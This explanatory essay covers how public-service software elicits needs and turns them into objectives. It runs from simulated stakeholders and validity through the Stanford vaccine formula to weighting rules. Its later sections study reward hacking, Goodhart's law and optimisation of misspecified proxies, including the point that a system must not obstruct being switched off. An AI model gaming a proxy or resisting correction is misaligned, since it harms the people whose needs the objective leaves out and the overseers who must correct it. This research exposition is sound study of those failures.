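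Personas take less effort for everyone involved. A persona is a fictional user with goals, habits and limits, whom a team keeps in mind while designing. GenderMag, a method that Margaret Burnett and colleagues published in 2016, uses personas who differ in traits such as confidence with computers, attitude to risk and willingness to learn by tinkering. At each step of a task, evaluators ask whether the persona would know what to do. They need a design to examine and some training, but no users. Mihaela Vorvoreanu and colleagues tested the method in 2019 by using it to find and fix problems in an existing product. Both women and men succeeded more often with the new version, and the gap between them disappeared.

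That is better evidence than most elicitation methods have, because it measures whether people could do the task afterwards. But those people could already use a computer. A successor, SocioeconomicMag, also considers whether a person has reliable access to technology, which is closer to the registry's problem. Even so, evaluators who walk a persona through a booking app will mainly find faults in the app. They may discover that she never gets past the first screen, but someone still has to suggest an alternative to the app, such as a desk at the clinic.

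### Interviews run by language models

Language models could interview far more people than human analysts have time for. In *LLMREI* (2025), models conducted requirements interviews similar in quality to human-led ones, and a detailed prompt reduced common interviewing mistakes. However, the models did not consistently draw out every requirement.

*ReqElicitGym* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measures how many of a client's requirements models miss. It contains 101 scenarios in which a client wants a website and gives a short, incomplete description. Each scenario has a list of implicit requirements, which the client reveals only in answer to suitable questions. Because the researchers wrote the lists, they could count the omissions, which is impossible in ordinary fieldwork. The best of seven models uncovered 32 percent of the implicit requirements. The models were moderately good at finding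 requirements about how the site should work and what it should contain, but they found almost none about its visual style.

The client in these interviews was another language model, GPT-5.1. Jin and colleagues tested how realistic it was by comparing its behaviour with that of real users in 33 interviews. Agreement on what the client revealed was 0.73, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which makes the simulation decent but imperfect. The interviewing models date from early 2026 at the latest, and newer ones may well do better.

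A more basic limit is that every requirement on the lists concerns a website's interaction, content or style, which leaves no obvious place for "I cannot use websites". Such studies also rarely include the people a registry would miss. *From Chat to Interview* (2026) tested an improved interviewing system with six participants, all students with a background in software engineering. An interview by text chat excludes many of the same people as an online survey. A model that telephoned people and spoke their language could reach more of them, though it would still need a way to find those without a phone.

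### Simulated stakeholders

Some researchers go further and have language models play the people being interviewed. Ataei and colleagues built one of the first such systems, Elicitron, in 2024, using OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo, and tried it on the design of a tent. It works in four stages:

1. The model invents users, giving each one a name, a description and a reason for including them.
2. Each simulated user imagines using the product and reports, for every step, an action, an observation and a challenge.
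3. The system interviews each user, with the imagined experience as context. In the tent study there was one open question and eleven about specific aspects such as weight, safety and cost.
4. A model picks out the needs in the answers and labels the latent ones.

The researchers compared ways of inventing the users. The descriptions varied more when the model wrote 20 in a single list, where it could see the earlier ones and avoid repeating them, than when it wrote each one separately. The researchers measured this variety by converting the texts into points in a mathematical space and calculating how much room the points took up. On a scale from 0 to 1, the single list averaged 0.87 and the separate descriptions averaged 0.27.

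A varied list can still leave people out. The 20 users on the single list included an adventure racer, an arctic explorer and a wildlife photographer, but nobody with a disability. When the researchers described a typical camper as young and very fit and asked for untypical ones, the model added one "Person with Physical Disability". The researchers' hand-written list had six people with impairments, including an elderly person with arthritis and a wheelchair user. It also had somebody short of money. So the model could simulate such people when they were specified, but mostly did not generate them unprompted.

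Some of the needs it then produced are sensible. The simulated camper with arthritis could not grip the small zip on the tent door and asked for a larger one. The wheelchair user wanted every zip, vent and light within reach from a seated position. Others are harder to judge. The visually impaired camper proposed a floor that slopes gently towards the door. A real blind camper might find this useful, or a nuisance to sleep on.

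No real campers checked any of this. Two raters counted a statement as a latent need if it implied a significant product change outside the categories in the questions or offered an innovative insight. The hand-written users produced 10.9 latent needs each, the untypical ones 9.9 and the unprompted ones 8.8. A statement could meet these criteria by being novel, whether or not it was true. The need for a bigger zip might not count, because ergonomics was one of the categories, even though zip size could affect whether somebody can use the tent.

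All three versions produced more latent needs per person than an earlier study with human interviews, and Ataei and colleagues present this as outperforming the traditional method. They could not test whether the difference was statistically significant because the earlier study did not report the variation in its results. Neither study included disabled people. The earlier one interviewed ordinary users under simulated conditions such as blindfolds, and the new one used a model to simulate disabled users. The simulation was cheap, at about $2.40 for the whole experiment.

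Later projects have built on the idea. *iReDev* (2025) ran Elicitron as a baseline, with ten simulated users per scenario, and treated the needs it produced as the users' requirements list. Others use simulated people to test finished products. *MatrAIx* (2026), for example, draws them from a pool of 8.3 billion personas.

### Needs that left no text

The main objection to all this, that a model can reproduce only the needs its training text records, is too strong if taken literally. A model can infer that someone with stiff fingers might struggle with a tent's small zip, even if nobody has written about arthritis and tents together. Many texts also describe the barriers that disabled people face, including the Indian court's list of faults in CoWIN, so a current model would probably mention the captcha if somebody asked it about blind users.

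The objection is much harder to answer for people who write little or nothing online. *Sleepless Nights, Sugary Days* (2025) notes that training data may come largely from English-speaking cultures and from people with a strong online presence. Models learn about adults who have never been online mostly from other people's descriptions of them. *Persona-L has Entered the Chat* (2024) warns that personas of groups missing from the training data may be oversimplified and stereotyped. Some facts that decide whether a registry works, such as how often a village's service centre is actually open, may not appear in any text.

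Models also misrepresent the groups they have information about. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, 2026) compared four models' simulated survey answers with those of real people and found that identity predicted attitudes far more strongly in the simulated answers. If models also exaggerate the link between identity and ability, a simulated 70-year-old will struggle with her phone just because she is 70. A ministry that relied on such simulations might offer lessons to older people who don't need them and overlook a 25-year-old who shares one phone with his family.

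Real data can correct some of this. *Sleepless Nights, Sugary Days* takes the characteristics of its simulated patients from health studies instead of having the model generate them, which should bring the mix of people closer to reality. *PersonaCite* (2026) bases its personas on recorded customer comments. For a registry, though, such comments would leave out people who never managed to become customers.

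Simulated people are also too easy to interview. In *Inspectable LLM-Simulated Participants for Qualitative Interview Rehearsal* (2026), researchers who practised on a tool called Rehearsim often found its answers plausible but unsurprising. One said the answers "covered everything" and left her hardly wanting to ask a follow-up question, whereas real answers often come out "bit by bit". Several worried that complete answers could hide weak questions. The blind woman whose son does her booking will not volunteer a list of accessibility faults, and an interviewer used to simulated users may not think to ask her why he does it.

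*Context-aware LLMs for healthcare requirements engineering* suggests a more modest role for models, drafting requirements to build on rather than replacing experts. A registry team could use a model to list possible barriers in an afternoon, then take the list to a clinic waiting room, where people could cross out what is wrong and add what is missing.

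## Turning several needs into one number

Good elicitation gives a team a list of needs, but software that ranks people or divides a budget usually uses a single score. Somebody has to decide how to measure each need and how much each measure should count. These decisions determine who gets served, even though they can look like technical details.

### Whether a measure captures the need

Social scientists often have to measure things they can't observe directly, such as intelligence or social class. They call these things constructs, and a measure has construct validity to the extent that it captures its construct. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, argue that computer scientists mostly lack this idea, and that many of the harms people blame on biased algorithms come from a mismatch between a construct and its measure. The mismatch is easy to overlook when one word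 covers both, as when a health ministry counts bookings and calls them "demand".

Reliability, unlike validity, is whether a measure gives the same result when nothing relevant has changed. Jacobs and Wallach cite a reliability failure that Human Rights Watch reported in Universal Credit, a British benefits system. The system measured a person's monthly income over a rolling period that began when she applied. If her employer paid her £1,000 on 30 March and £1,000 on 29 April, both payments could fall within one period. The system then treated her as earning £2,000 a month and reduced her benefit. The developers could have caught this by checking whether the start date changed the result.

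Validity is harder to check because no single test can establish it. Jacobs and Wallach describe seven aspects of validity and treat it as a matter of degree. The table shows how these aspects apply to "bookings per day" as a measure of how well a vaccination registry protects people.

| Aspect | Question | Applied to bookings per day |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | Large cities have more bookings than villages, as one would expect |
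| Content validity | Does the measure cover everything relevant and nothing else? | It omits walk-in doses and includes missed appointments |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with sound measures of the same thing? | A door-to-door survey of who has had a dose would show this |
| Discriminant validity | Does it follow some other construct instead? | It may mostly follow smartphone ownership |
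| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that are not part of it? | Districts with more bookings should later have fewer people in hospital |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it support well-founded claims about the subject? | If coverage falls with distance from a clinic, bookings should fall too |
| Consequential validity | What happens once people use it? | Managers may close a staffed desk because it adds few bookings |

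Agreement with another measure is reassuring only if that measure is sound. Some US courts use scores that estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and one widely used score counts any new arrest within two years as reoffending. It would probably agree well with other scores that rely on arrests, but all of them would miss crimes that led to no arrest and count arrests of innocent people as reoffending. Bookings made through an app would likewise agree with logins to it, since neither includes people who cannot open the app.

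These ideas have reached AI research slowly. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to language models that grade the output of other models. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) reports that construct validity still receives limited attention in AI evaluation.

### Health costs as a stand-in for health needs

US health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to find the patients who would benefit most. Nobody can observe that benefit in advance, so developers assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most, and used each patient's predicted cost of care as a measure of need.

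*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) tested one widely used commercial algorithm of this type. By industry estimates, health systems apply such tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year. The researchers had information that outsiders rarely get, including the algorithm's inputs and scores, the quantity it predicted and the patients' later health records. The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, excluding race, to predict each patient's total medical costs for the following year. The hospital automatically put forward patients in the top 3 percent of scores and asked doctors to consider everyone above the 55th percentile.

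The algorithm predicted costs well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But at the score that triggered automatic referral, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. At any given score, Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients.

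Both results can hold because the health system spends an average of $1,801 less per year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including discrimination, mistrust of doctors, and poverty, which can make it hard to get to a clinic even with insurance. Predicting cost more accurately would not have helped, since an accurate forecast would reproduce this difference. In engineering terms, the algorithm passed verification but failed validation. This failure is separate from Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less useful once people aim at it, because the proxy was wrong from the start.

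To estimate the effect on referrals, the researchers simulated replacing a healthier White patient just above the threshold with a sicker Black patient just below it, and repeated the swap until the patients at the threshold were equally ill. The Black share of automatic referrals rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The simulation measured need by the number of chronic conditions, which is also a proxy. People who seldom see a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses, so the real gap could be larger.

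The researchers then trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only what each one predicted. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3 percent.

| What the model predicted | Share of all patients' costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
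| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black. It also selected patients who accounted for less of the spending, which matters to a hospital that runs the programme partly to save money. Predicting cost was still a reasonable choice, because insurance claims record costs well and the Society of Actuaries had used cost prediction to judge the ten most widely used algorithms.

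Doctors could correct the scores but changed little. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 percent, and choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score would have given 26.9 percent.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country and confirmed the bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84 percent. They planned to include an improved predictor in a future version. The 84 percent comes from recalculating scores on existing data, so it does not measure how many more sick patients got a nurse.

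The researchers later offered free help to other organisations that wanted to remove bias from health algorithms, according to *Research Insights*, published by NIHCM, the foundation that helped fund the study. *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (Shen, Tao and colleagues, 2023) cites the case as a warning against checking only the data itself. Even with accurate cost records, recognising the bias would require knowing that equally sick people do not get equal care.

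### Stanford's vaccine score

Combining cost and health in one index requires deciding how much each should count. Stanford Medicine in California had to make a similar decision in December 2020, when it received about 5,000 doses of COVID-19 vaccine, too few for its staff. The initial goals in the California Department of Public Health's *Allocation Guidelines COVID-19 Vaccine Phase 1A* (2020) were to keep the health system working and to prevent severe illness in those at highest risk. The first goal favours staff likely to catch the virus at work, and the second favours older staff.

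Stanford gave each employee a score from 0 to 3.48 and prioritized those with the highest scores for vaccination. PBS's *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm* points out that the software only applied rules people had written, without machine learning. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm* (2020) published a slide listing the inputs, which the hospital confirmed, and BigDATAwire's *Algorithm Gets the Blame for COVID-19 Vaccine Snafu* (2020) gives the wording of the job-based inputs.

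| Input | What it seems to stand for | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Age, with points for those about 65 and over or 25 and under | Personal risk | Gives no points to most doctors in training |
| Prevalence of COVID-19 in the job role and department | Risk of infection | Hard to assign to someone who moves between departments |
| Percentage positive for COVID-19 in the job role and department | Risk of infection | Almost the same as prevalence, so it may count one thing twice |
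| The job role's share of all COVID-19 tests collected at Stanford | Possibly exposure | Depends on how much testing took place, as well as on risk |
| State health department guidelines | Official priorities | The hospital had to decide how many points they were worth |

Only seven of Stanford Medicine's roughly 1,300 residents and fellows were in the first batch for vaccination, according to an open letter from the chief residents, reported in The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine passes over front-line residents, fellows in initial vaccine allocation* (2020). Residents are doctors training in a hospital after medical school, and fellows are training further in a speciality. Many were treating COVID-19 patients, but some senior doctors working from home got places ahead of them.

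The number of people the batch could cover is less certain. BigDATAwire calculated that 5,000 doses would vaccinate 2,500 people, at two doses each. But The Stanford Daily reported that Stanford had vaccinated nearly 4,000 staff who worked with patients by 21 December, so it was evidently not holding back half the batch for second doses.

An email quoted in Palo Alto Online's *Stanford's resident doctors largely cut out of first COVID-19 vaccinations* (2020) gave two explanations that residents had heard for their low scores. It said that they got zero points for location because they moved between units and had no "location" to enter in the formula, and that they got fewer points because they were young. Few residents can have qualified for the formula's points for being under 25, since most American doctors are older than that when they finish medical school.

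The hospital at first declined to confirm these details, but Mary Leonard, who chaired paediatrics, later gave a compatible account in a statement to her department, which The Stanford Daily reported. The formula placed most residents and fellows within the first 10,000 doses, and the leaders did not realise that age would push almost all of them out of the first 5,000.

The missing location was a measurement error. A blank meant that a doctor had no fixed unit, but the formula scored it like a low risk of infection. Doctors who rotate between units may in fact meet more infected patients than most. The effect of age came from weighting. Niraj Sehgal, the chief medical officer, said that giving more weight to caring for COVID-19 patients would have put a different group further back, "perhaps at the expense of other equity goals". Ziad Obermeyer, who led the study of health costs, thought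 the formula gave too much weight to who would become seriously ill and too little to who would be infected. In an interview reprinted in Government Technology as *Stanford Vaccine Algorithm Left Frontline Workers at Back of Line*, he also objected to leaders blaming the algorithm "as if the algorithm has a mind of its own".

Counting the people on the list by job would have exposed the problem before anyone got a dose. The chief residents wrote that leaders knew of the error on Tuesday 15 December, three days before vaccinations began. Sehgal did not comment on that, but said that lists intended for review had gone out and staff had taken them as final. After a protest on 18 December, the hospital dropped the formula and asked department heads to name the people at highest risk. By the following Monday it had vaccinated more than 600 residents and fellows. The revised method still considered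 age and health but put more emphasis on exposure, with three levels for different workplaces.

The University of California's medical centre in San Francisco did not use a formula. A group of doctors, administrators and ethics experts put everyone who worked in its COVID-19 units and emergency rooms, including cleaners, in the same priority group for vaccination. One surgeon got her early appointment through a lottery. Nurses and residents made up just over half of the first 896 people vaccinated there. Grouping people by workplace is cruder than scoring them, but it makes it much easier to see who will come first.

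### Dividing a budget between two groups

With five inputs and thousands of employees, it was hard to foresee what a change in weight would do. A smaller example makes this easier. Suppose a registry serves 1,000 adults who all want an appointment. Of these, 700 can book online, at 1 unit of staff cost each, and 300 need help to book, at 3 units each. Serving everyone would cost 1,600 units, but the budget is 900. If x is the number of online bookers served and y the number of assisted people, any plan must satisfy

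x + 3y ≤ 900, with x ≤ 700 and y ≤ 300

The simplest objective is the number of bookings, x + y. An online booking uses fewer units than an assisted one, so the registry serves all 700 online bookers and uses the remaining units to serve 66 assisted people, with 2 units left over. This plan reaches 766 people, the most possible, but only 22 percent of the people who need help get an appointment.

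The ministry may find this too low and decide to give each assisted person a weight, w, so that the objective becomes x + wy. A unit of budget then earns 1 point if the registry spends it on online bookings and w/3 points if it spends it on help. The registry therefore funds online bookings first when w is below 3 and help first when w is above 3. In the second case, serving all 300 assisted people uses up the whole budget, leaving nothing for the other 700. With a weight of 4, this plan scores 1,200 points, compared with 964 for the plan that serves 700 people online and 66 with help. When w is exactly 3, every plan that spends the full budget scores 900, so the objective does not distinguish between them.

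Raising the weight therefore has almost no effect on who gets appointments until it passes a threshold. Going from 1 to 2.9 moves one appointment to the assisted group, and only because people come in whole numbers. Going from 2.9 to 3.1 takes the appointments away from everyone who books online.

The switch happens when the weight equals the ratio of the two costs, so a small error in the cost estimate can trigger it too. Suppose the ministry sets the weight at 3. If help costs 2.9 units, the registry will serve all 300 assisted people and only 30 others. If it costs 3.1 units, the registry will serve nearly all the online bookers and about 65 assisted people. In reality, costs vary from person to person, so the switch would come in several smaller jumps.

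An extreme result can be correct. If people who need help were four times as likely to die of the disease, a weight of 4 would reflect that, and serving only them would save the most lives. The problem comes when somebody adjusts a weight to find a compromise, because this kind of objective has no stable one.

A floor, which guarantees each group a minimum, can produce one. Suppose at least half of each group must get an appointment, and the registry then maximises bookings. Booking half of the assisted group, or 150 people, takes 450 units. The remaining 450 units cover 450 online bookings, so the total falls to 600. The Indian Supreme Court's proposal for a daily quota of on-site places was a similar floor.

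Another way is to make each further appointment in a group count for less than the one before, which economists call diminishing returns. A common version uses logarithms. If a = x/700 and b = y/300 are the shares of each group served, the registry maximises

700 ln(a) + 300 ln(b)

One more online booking adds about 700/x to this total, and one more assisted booking adds about 300/y. At the best split, a unit of budget must add the same amount in either group, or else moving it would raise the total. An assisted booking costs 3 units, so

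700/x = (300/y)/3, which gives x = 7y

The budget then becomes 7y + 3y = 900, so the registry serves 90 assisted people and 630 online bookers. The effective weight on assisted people is high when the registry has served few of them and falls as it serves more. The plan is also much less sensitive to errors. If help takes 3.1 units of the budget instead of 3, the registry serves 87 assisted people instead of 90 and still serves 630 online bookers.

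### Choosing between the rules

The table compares these plans with one that gives both groups the same share, as high as the budget allows.

| Rule | Online bookers served | Assisted people served | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most bookings | 700 (100%) | 66 (22%) | 766 |
| Diminishing returns (logarithms) | 630 (90%) | 90 (30%) | 720 |
| Floor of 50% for each group | 450 (64%) | 150 (50%) | 600 |
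| Highest equal share | 393 (56%) | 169 (56%) | 562 |
| Weight of 4 for assisted people | 0 (0%) | 300 (100%) | 300 |

A weighted sum is simple to write and optimise, but it means a large enough gain elsewhere can make up for any loss. There is a good argument for a sum that counts each person once, because someone who did not know which group she would belong to would have the best chance of an appointment, nearly 77 percent, under the plan with the most bookings. But people do know which group they belong to, and a government that applies the same reasoning to vaccines, pensions and school places will keep leaving out the same people.

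A floor rules out some losses, and anyone can check whether the registry has met it. The number is somewhat arbitrary, though, and may be impossible to achieve. With 900 units, no floor above about 56 percent can hold for both groups, and with 700 units even the 50 percent floor is impossible. A floor also gives no reason to help the 151st assisted person, and it protects only the groups it names. Suppose 20 of the 300 people need a home visit that takes 6 units. The registry can meet its floor with the fewest units by serving 150 of the other 280 and none of those 20.

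Using logarithms avoids the arbitrary threshold and never leaves a named group with nothing, because the logarithm of a share falls without limit as the share approaches zero. But under this rule somebody who needs help still has only a third of an online booker's chance, and a minister may struggle to explain to that person why 30 percent is the right figure.

Strict priority means satisfying one aim as far as possible before considering the next. It works well when the first aim is limited, as with vaccinating the staff of one intensive care unit, but if the first aim can absorb the whole budget, the second gets nothing. Giving strict priority to people who need help produces the same plan as a weight of 4. A gentler form always gives priority to whichever group is currently worse off, which leads to the highest equal share.

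The ministry could also keep the objectives separate and choose between complete plans. Software can calculate the Pareto front, the set of plans in which no group can gain unless another loses. Shen and colleagues count this among the things engineers already know how to do. In the registry, practically every plan that spends the whole budget is on the front, so the calculation rules out very little. It does show the minister that each additional assisted person means three fewer online bookings. Weighing such trade-offs is manageable with two groups but much harder with ten.

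No matter how the ministry combines its aims, it still has to check whether the result matches what it wanted. Shen and colleagues say that measuring this match is an unsolved problem in many areas where people use AI. In their example, engineers define safe driving as always giving way, so the car never turns at a busy junction.

### Whether a single reward is enough

AI researchers have had a related dispute about reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is normally a single number, or scalar. In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver and colleagues proposed that maximising reward alone could produce all the abilities people associate with intelligence. A squirrel trying to get food, for example, has to perceive its surroundings, remember where it hid its nuts and plan for winter, so these abilities need no separate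 goals. Silver and colleagues did not see multiple aims as an obstacle, since a single reward can represent a weighted combination of objectives or a dislike of risk.

In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022), Peter Vamplew and colleagues disagreed only with the assumption that the reward must be a single number. They proposed a vector, which keeps a separate number for each objective. They argued that a weighted sum cannot express every preference that people have, and that an agent that has learned only the sum may have to start again when priorities change. They also considered it too dangerous to build a very capable, general AI system that maximises one number, because it might behave unsafely or unethically.

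The registry gives each side some support. The logarithmic objective is a single number and still produces a compromise, so the problem is the weighted sum with fixed weights, not the use of a scalar in itself. But an agent normally adds up rewards as it goes, and under the logarithmic rule the value of the next appointment depends on how many people in each group already have one. Somebody therefore has to keep a separate count for each group and make it available to the agent, which is much of what Vamplew and colleagues want.

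Strict priority is harder to express as a single number. In the registry, any weight above 3 puts assisted people first, because the costs are known and the numbers are small. But if even a tiny gain in the first aim should outweigh any possible gain in the second, no finite weight is enough in general.

The two papers also address partly different questions. Silver and colleagues were mainly explaining where intelligence might come from, which does not show which goals are safe to give a machine. For a public service, the strongest point on Vamplew's side is probably that priorities can change. If a ministry raises its floor from 50 to 55 percent, it can work out a new plan from separate counts, but not from a single total.

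### Who sets the weights when people disagree

Whoever writes the formula usually sets the weights. Angela Primbas, a resident at Stanford, told The Stanford Daily that the hospital had left residents, senior doctors, programme directors and department chairs out of the decision. Chief residents later met the administrators, and the hospital agreed to give doctors in training more representation.

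Jacobs and Wallach separate two disagreements that are easy to confuse in such meetings. People may disagree about what fairness means, which is a dispute about values, or agree on its meaning but disagree about how to measure it, which is largely a technical matter. Jacobs and Wallach argue that people should debate values openly, because those affected by a system will find it hard to take part once the dispute is expressed in mathematics.

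Social choice theory studies ways of combining many people's preferences into one decision. No method is perfect, but some suit a given purpose better than others. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer et al., 2024) proposes applying the theory to AI. Developers often train language models on people's judgements of which answer is better, and the training blends conflicting judgements in ways that nobody explicitly chose. In one version of the proposal, several people would rank the same answers, a voting rule would combine their rankings into one, and developers would train the model on the result. The proposal is part of pluralistic alignment, a line of research that aims to build AI systems that can serve people with different values.

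This makes the method of combining judgements visible, so people can argue about it, but they still have to choose one. Suppose all 1,000 adults in the registry rank four of the plans: the one with the most bookings, the logarithmic one, the 50 percent floor and the weight of 4. If they vote only in their own interest, the 700 online bookers will rank them in that order and the other 300 in reverse. A simple majority vote picks the plan with the most bookings. So does the Borda count, which gives 3 points for a first place, 2 for a second and 1 for a third. The four plans get 2,100, 1,700, 1,300 and 900 points. A rule that gave priority to the worse-off group would pick the floor.

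Real voters might be more generous, since many of the 700 will have a parent or grandparent who needs help. The ministry would also have to decide how people vote. If it held the vote in the booking app, only the 700 could take part.

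## What optimisation does to the needs an objective leaves out

A need that the objective omits is worse off than one with a low weight, which may still get some resources. The system can keep improving its score by taking resources away from the omitted need for as long as they are useful elsewhere, even if nobody intends this.

### Ten hours of staff time

Suppose a clinic divides 10 staff hours a day between running online booking (x hours) and helping people book at a desk or by telephone (y hours), and that the true value of a split is ln x + ln y, so both tasks have diminishing returns. Software sets the rota to maximise x alone.

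| Online hours (x, the objective) | Hours of help (y) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 3.04 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 7 | 3 | 3.04 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |

The true value rises at first because the clinic started with too few online hours. An extra hour online adds roughly 1/x and losing an hour of help subtracts roughly 1/y, so the gain is larger than the loss while x is smaller than y. The gain and loss are equal at five hours each, and each further hour moved online lowers the value. At seven online hours the value is back where it started, and in the last row the help desk is open for six minutes a day.

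Early success therefore does not show that the objective is right. In a pilot that took the clinic from 3 to 5 online hours, bookings and the true value would both rise. An honest evaluator might well recommend using the software everywhere, although the same software with the same objective would later cause harm.

### The general result

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a general version of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, the state of the world, s, is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute that people value. Utility, U, rises with every attribute. A constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, limits which states are possible, and C also rises with every attribute, so the attributes can't all increase without limit. Each attribute i has a lowest possible value, bᵢ. People can describe only J of the L attributes to the system, and they give it a proxy that rises with those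 J. The model's only assumption about how the system works is that it changes the world step by step towards the highest proxy score it can reach.

Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the proxy includes only the first two. Utility rises, levels off and then drops below where it started. The same happens with every other pair of attributes the designers could have chosen.

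The theorem has two conditions:

1. For every level of utility u, the set of possible states with at least that much utility is compact, meaning that it includes its own edges and does not stretch to infinity. Loosely, if anyone pushes the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or bad.
2. An omitted attribute can fall far enough. More exactly, its lowest possible value is below some threshold, which depends on u and on the proxy.

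When both conditions hold, maximising the proxy eventually brings utility down to u or lower, however low u is. The first condition is also necessary, because without it a system could maximise some proxy while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

The proof starts with the acceptable states, which are the possible states with utility of at least u. Because this set is compact, one of its states has the highest proxy score. Lowering an omitted attribute slightly in that state frees resources, which can be used to raise an attribute in the proxy. The resulting state is possible and has a higher proxy score, because the proxy doesn't include the lowered attribute. No acceptable state scores that high, so the new state must be unacceptable. A system that keeps approaching the best possible score will therefore end up outside the acceptable set.

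The clinic can go as far as 7 online hours and 3 desk hours without ending up worse off than it started. Any further move towards online booking raises the objective and lowers the value. The second condition matters here too, because a rule that kept the desk open for three hours a day would force the software to stop at 7 and 3, leaving the clinic no worse off than it began. With a minimum of one hour, the value would fall to 2.20.

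### When needs do not compete, or optimisation is weak

The proof assumes that cutting one attribute frees resources for another. If online booking ran entirely on servers and used no staff time, closing the desk would not help the software meet its objective. People who need help would be no worse off, and they might even gain if those who can book online stopped queueing at the desk. Some of the accessibility faults in CoWIN come close to this case, since linking a table's headings to its cells takes nothing away from sighted users. But it does take a developer's time, which a team rewarded for faster bookings may never spend.

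The first condition also contains a judgement about values. If the true value were x + y instead of ln x + ln y, every split of the ten hours would be worth 10. Closing the desk would not reduce the value, so the theorem would not guarantee a loss. The theorem applies to the clinic only if losing the last hour of help is worse than losing the first. That judgement is easy to defend for a public service, but someone who cares only about the total could reject it.

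Weak optimisation may do no harm. Software that stopped at five online hours would leave the clinic in its best possible state, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several works that discuss limiting a system's optimising power as a remedy. But it is hard to know when to stop, because nothing about the objective changes at five hours and the theorem describes only what happens eventually, not how soon. A manager who redoes the rota once a year will probably leave the desk alone out of habit, which would not restrain software that revises the rota every night.

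### Two remedies and their costs

One of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's two remedies is to make the system leave every unmentioned attribute as it was. Any gain in the proxy is then a real gain, because nothing else has changed. In the clinic, this would protect all seven hours of help. But the clinic has no spare hours, so online booking would stay at three hours and the software could do nothing, even though a better split exists. The rule is also hard to implement, because the system has to avoid affecting many things that nobody has listed.

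The other remedy lets people change the objective, or switch the system off, at regular intervals. This guarantees very little by itself, because the system could wreck an unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain before anyone checks. The only safe choice would then be to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also assume that the system is efficient, meaning it gives up one thing only to get more of another. Under that assumption, people should update the proxy at each check to include the attributes for which a little more resource would currently add the most utility. A higher proxy score then means higher utility, as long as the world stays close to the state people last checked.

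For the clinic, this would mean setting the objective to online hours at the start and stopping the software at five. The ministry would need to check often enough to keep up with the software's changes to the rota, and the software must not be able to obstruct it. The ministry would also need to know what an hour of help is worth, because if it looked only at bookings it would see no reason to change anything. In theory, combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state, but only if the demanding assumptions of both hold. Other researchers propose keeping the system uncertain about its objective.

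### Goodhart's law and hackable proxies

The clinic is an example of Goodhart's law, which takes its name from the British economist Charles Goodhart. In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways a measure can fail once people aim at it:

- **Regressional:** Every score contains some luck or error, so choosing the highest scores also selects the largest errors. If a ministry rewards the ten districts with the most recorded doses, some may have won through double entries.
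- **Extremal:** A measure that follows the goal in ordinary conditions may stop doing so at extreme values, as online hours do in the clinic.
- **Causal:** A measure and a goal may rise together without one producing the other. Districts with more bookings may have more vaccinated people because both depend on supply, in which case urging people to book will not create any doses.
- **Adversarial:** Somebody with other aims takes advantage of the measure, for example by booking slots to resell them.

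Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy is safe from such failures. They call a proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. They showed that if the system may follow any policy (a rule for choosing actions), including policies that choose partly at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards is constant, which would make that reward useless as a guide.

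Skalse and colleagues show that a narrower objective is usually not a modest version of the full one, because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the system takes each action in each situation. Suppose the true reward is one point for every booking, online or assisted, and the proxy counts only online bookings. A policy that produces one more online booking and two fewer assisted ones scores higher on the proxy and lower on the true reward.

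Their result shows that a harmful policy exists, but training may not find it. The result also has exceptions when the system must choose from a finite list of policies. If the clinic's software could choose only between three, four and five online hours, more online hours would always mean more value, and the proxy would be safe. But somebody would have to know the true values to draw up that list.

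*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a more lenient definition, under which reward hacking occurs only when the optimised policy achieves less true reward than the starting policy. At six online hours, the clinic is past its best but still better off than at the start, so reward hacking would occur only past seven hours. This definition is more practical because designers usually know where they started, but it doesn't count a system as reward hacking even if it loses most of the gains it could have made.

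### Reward hacking in language models

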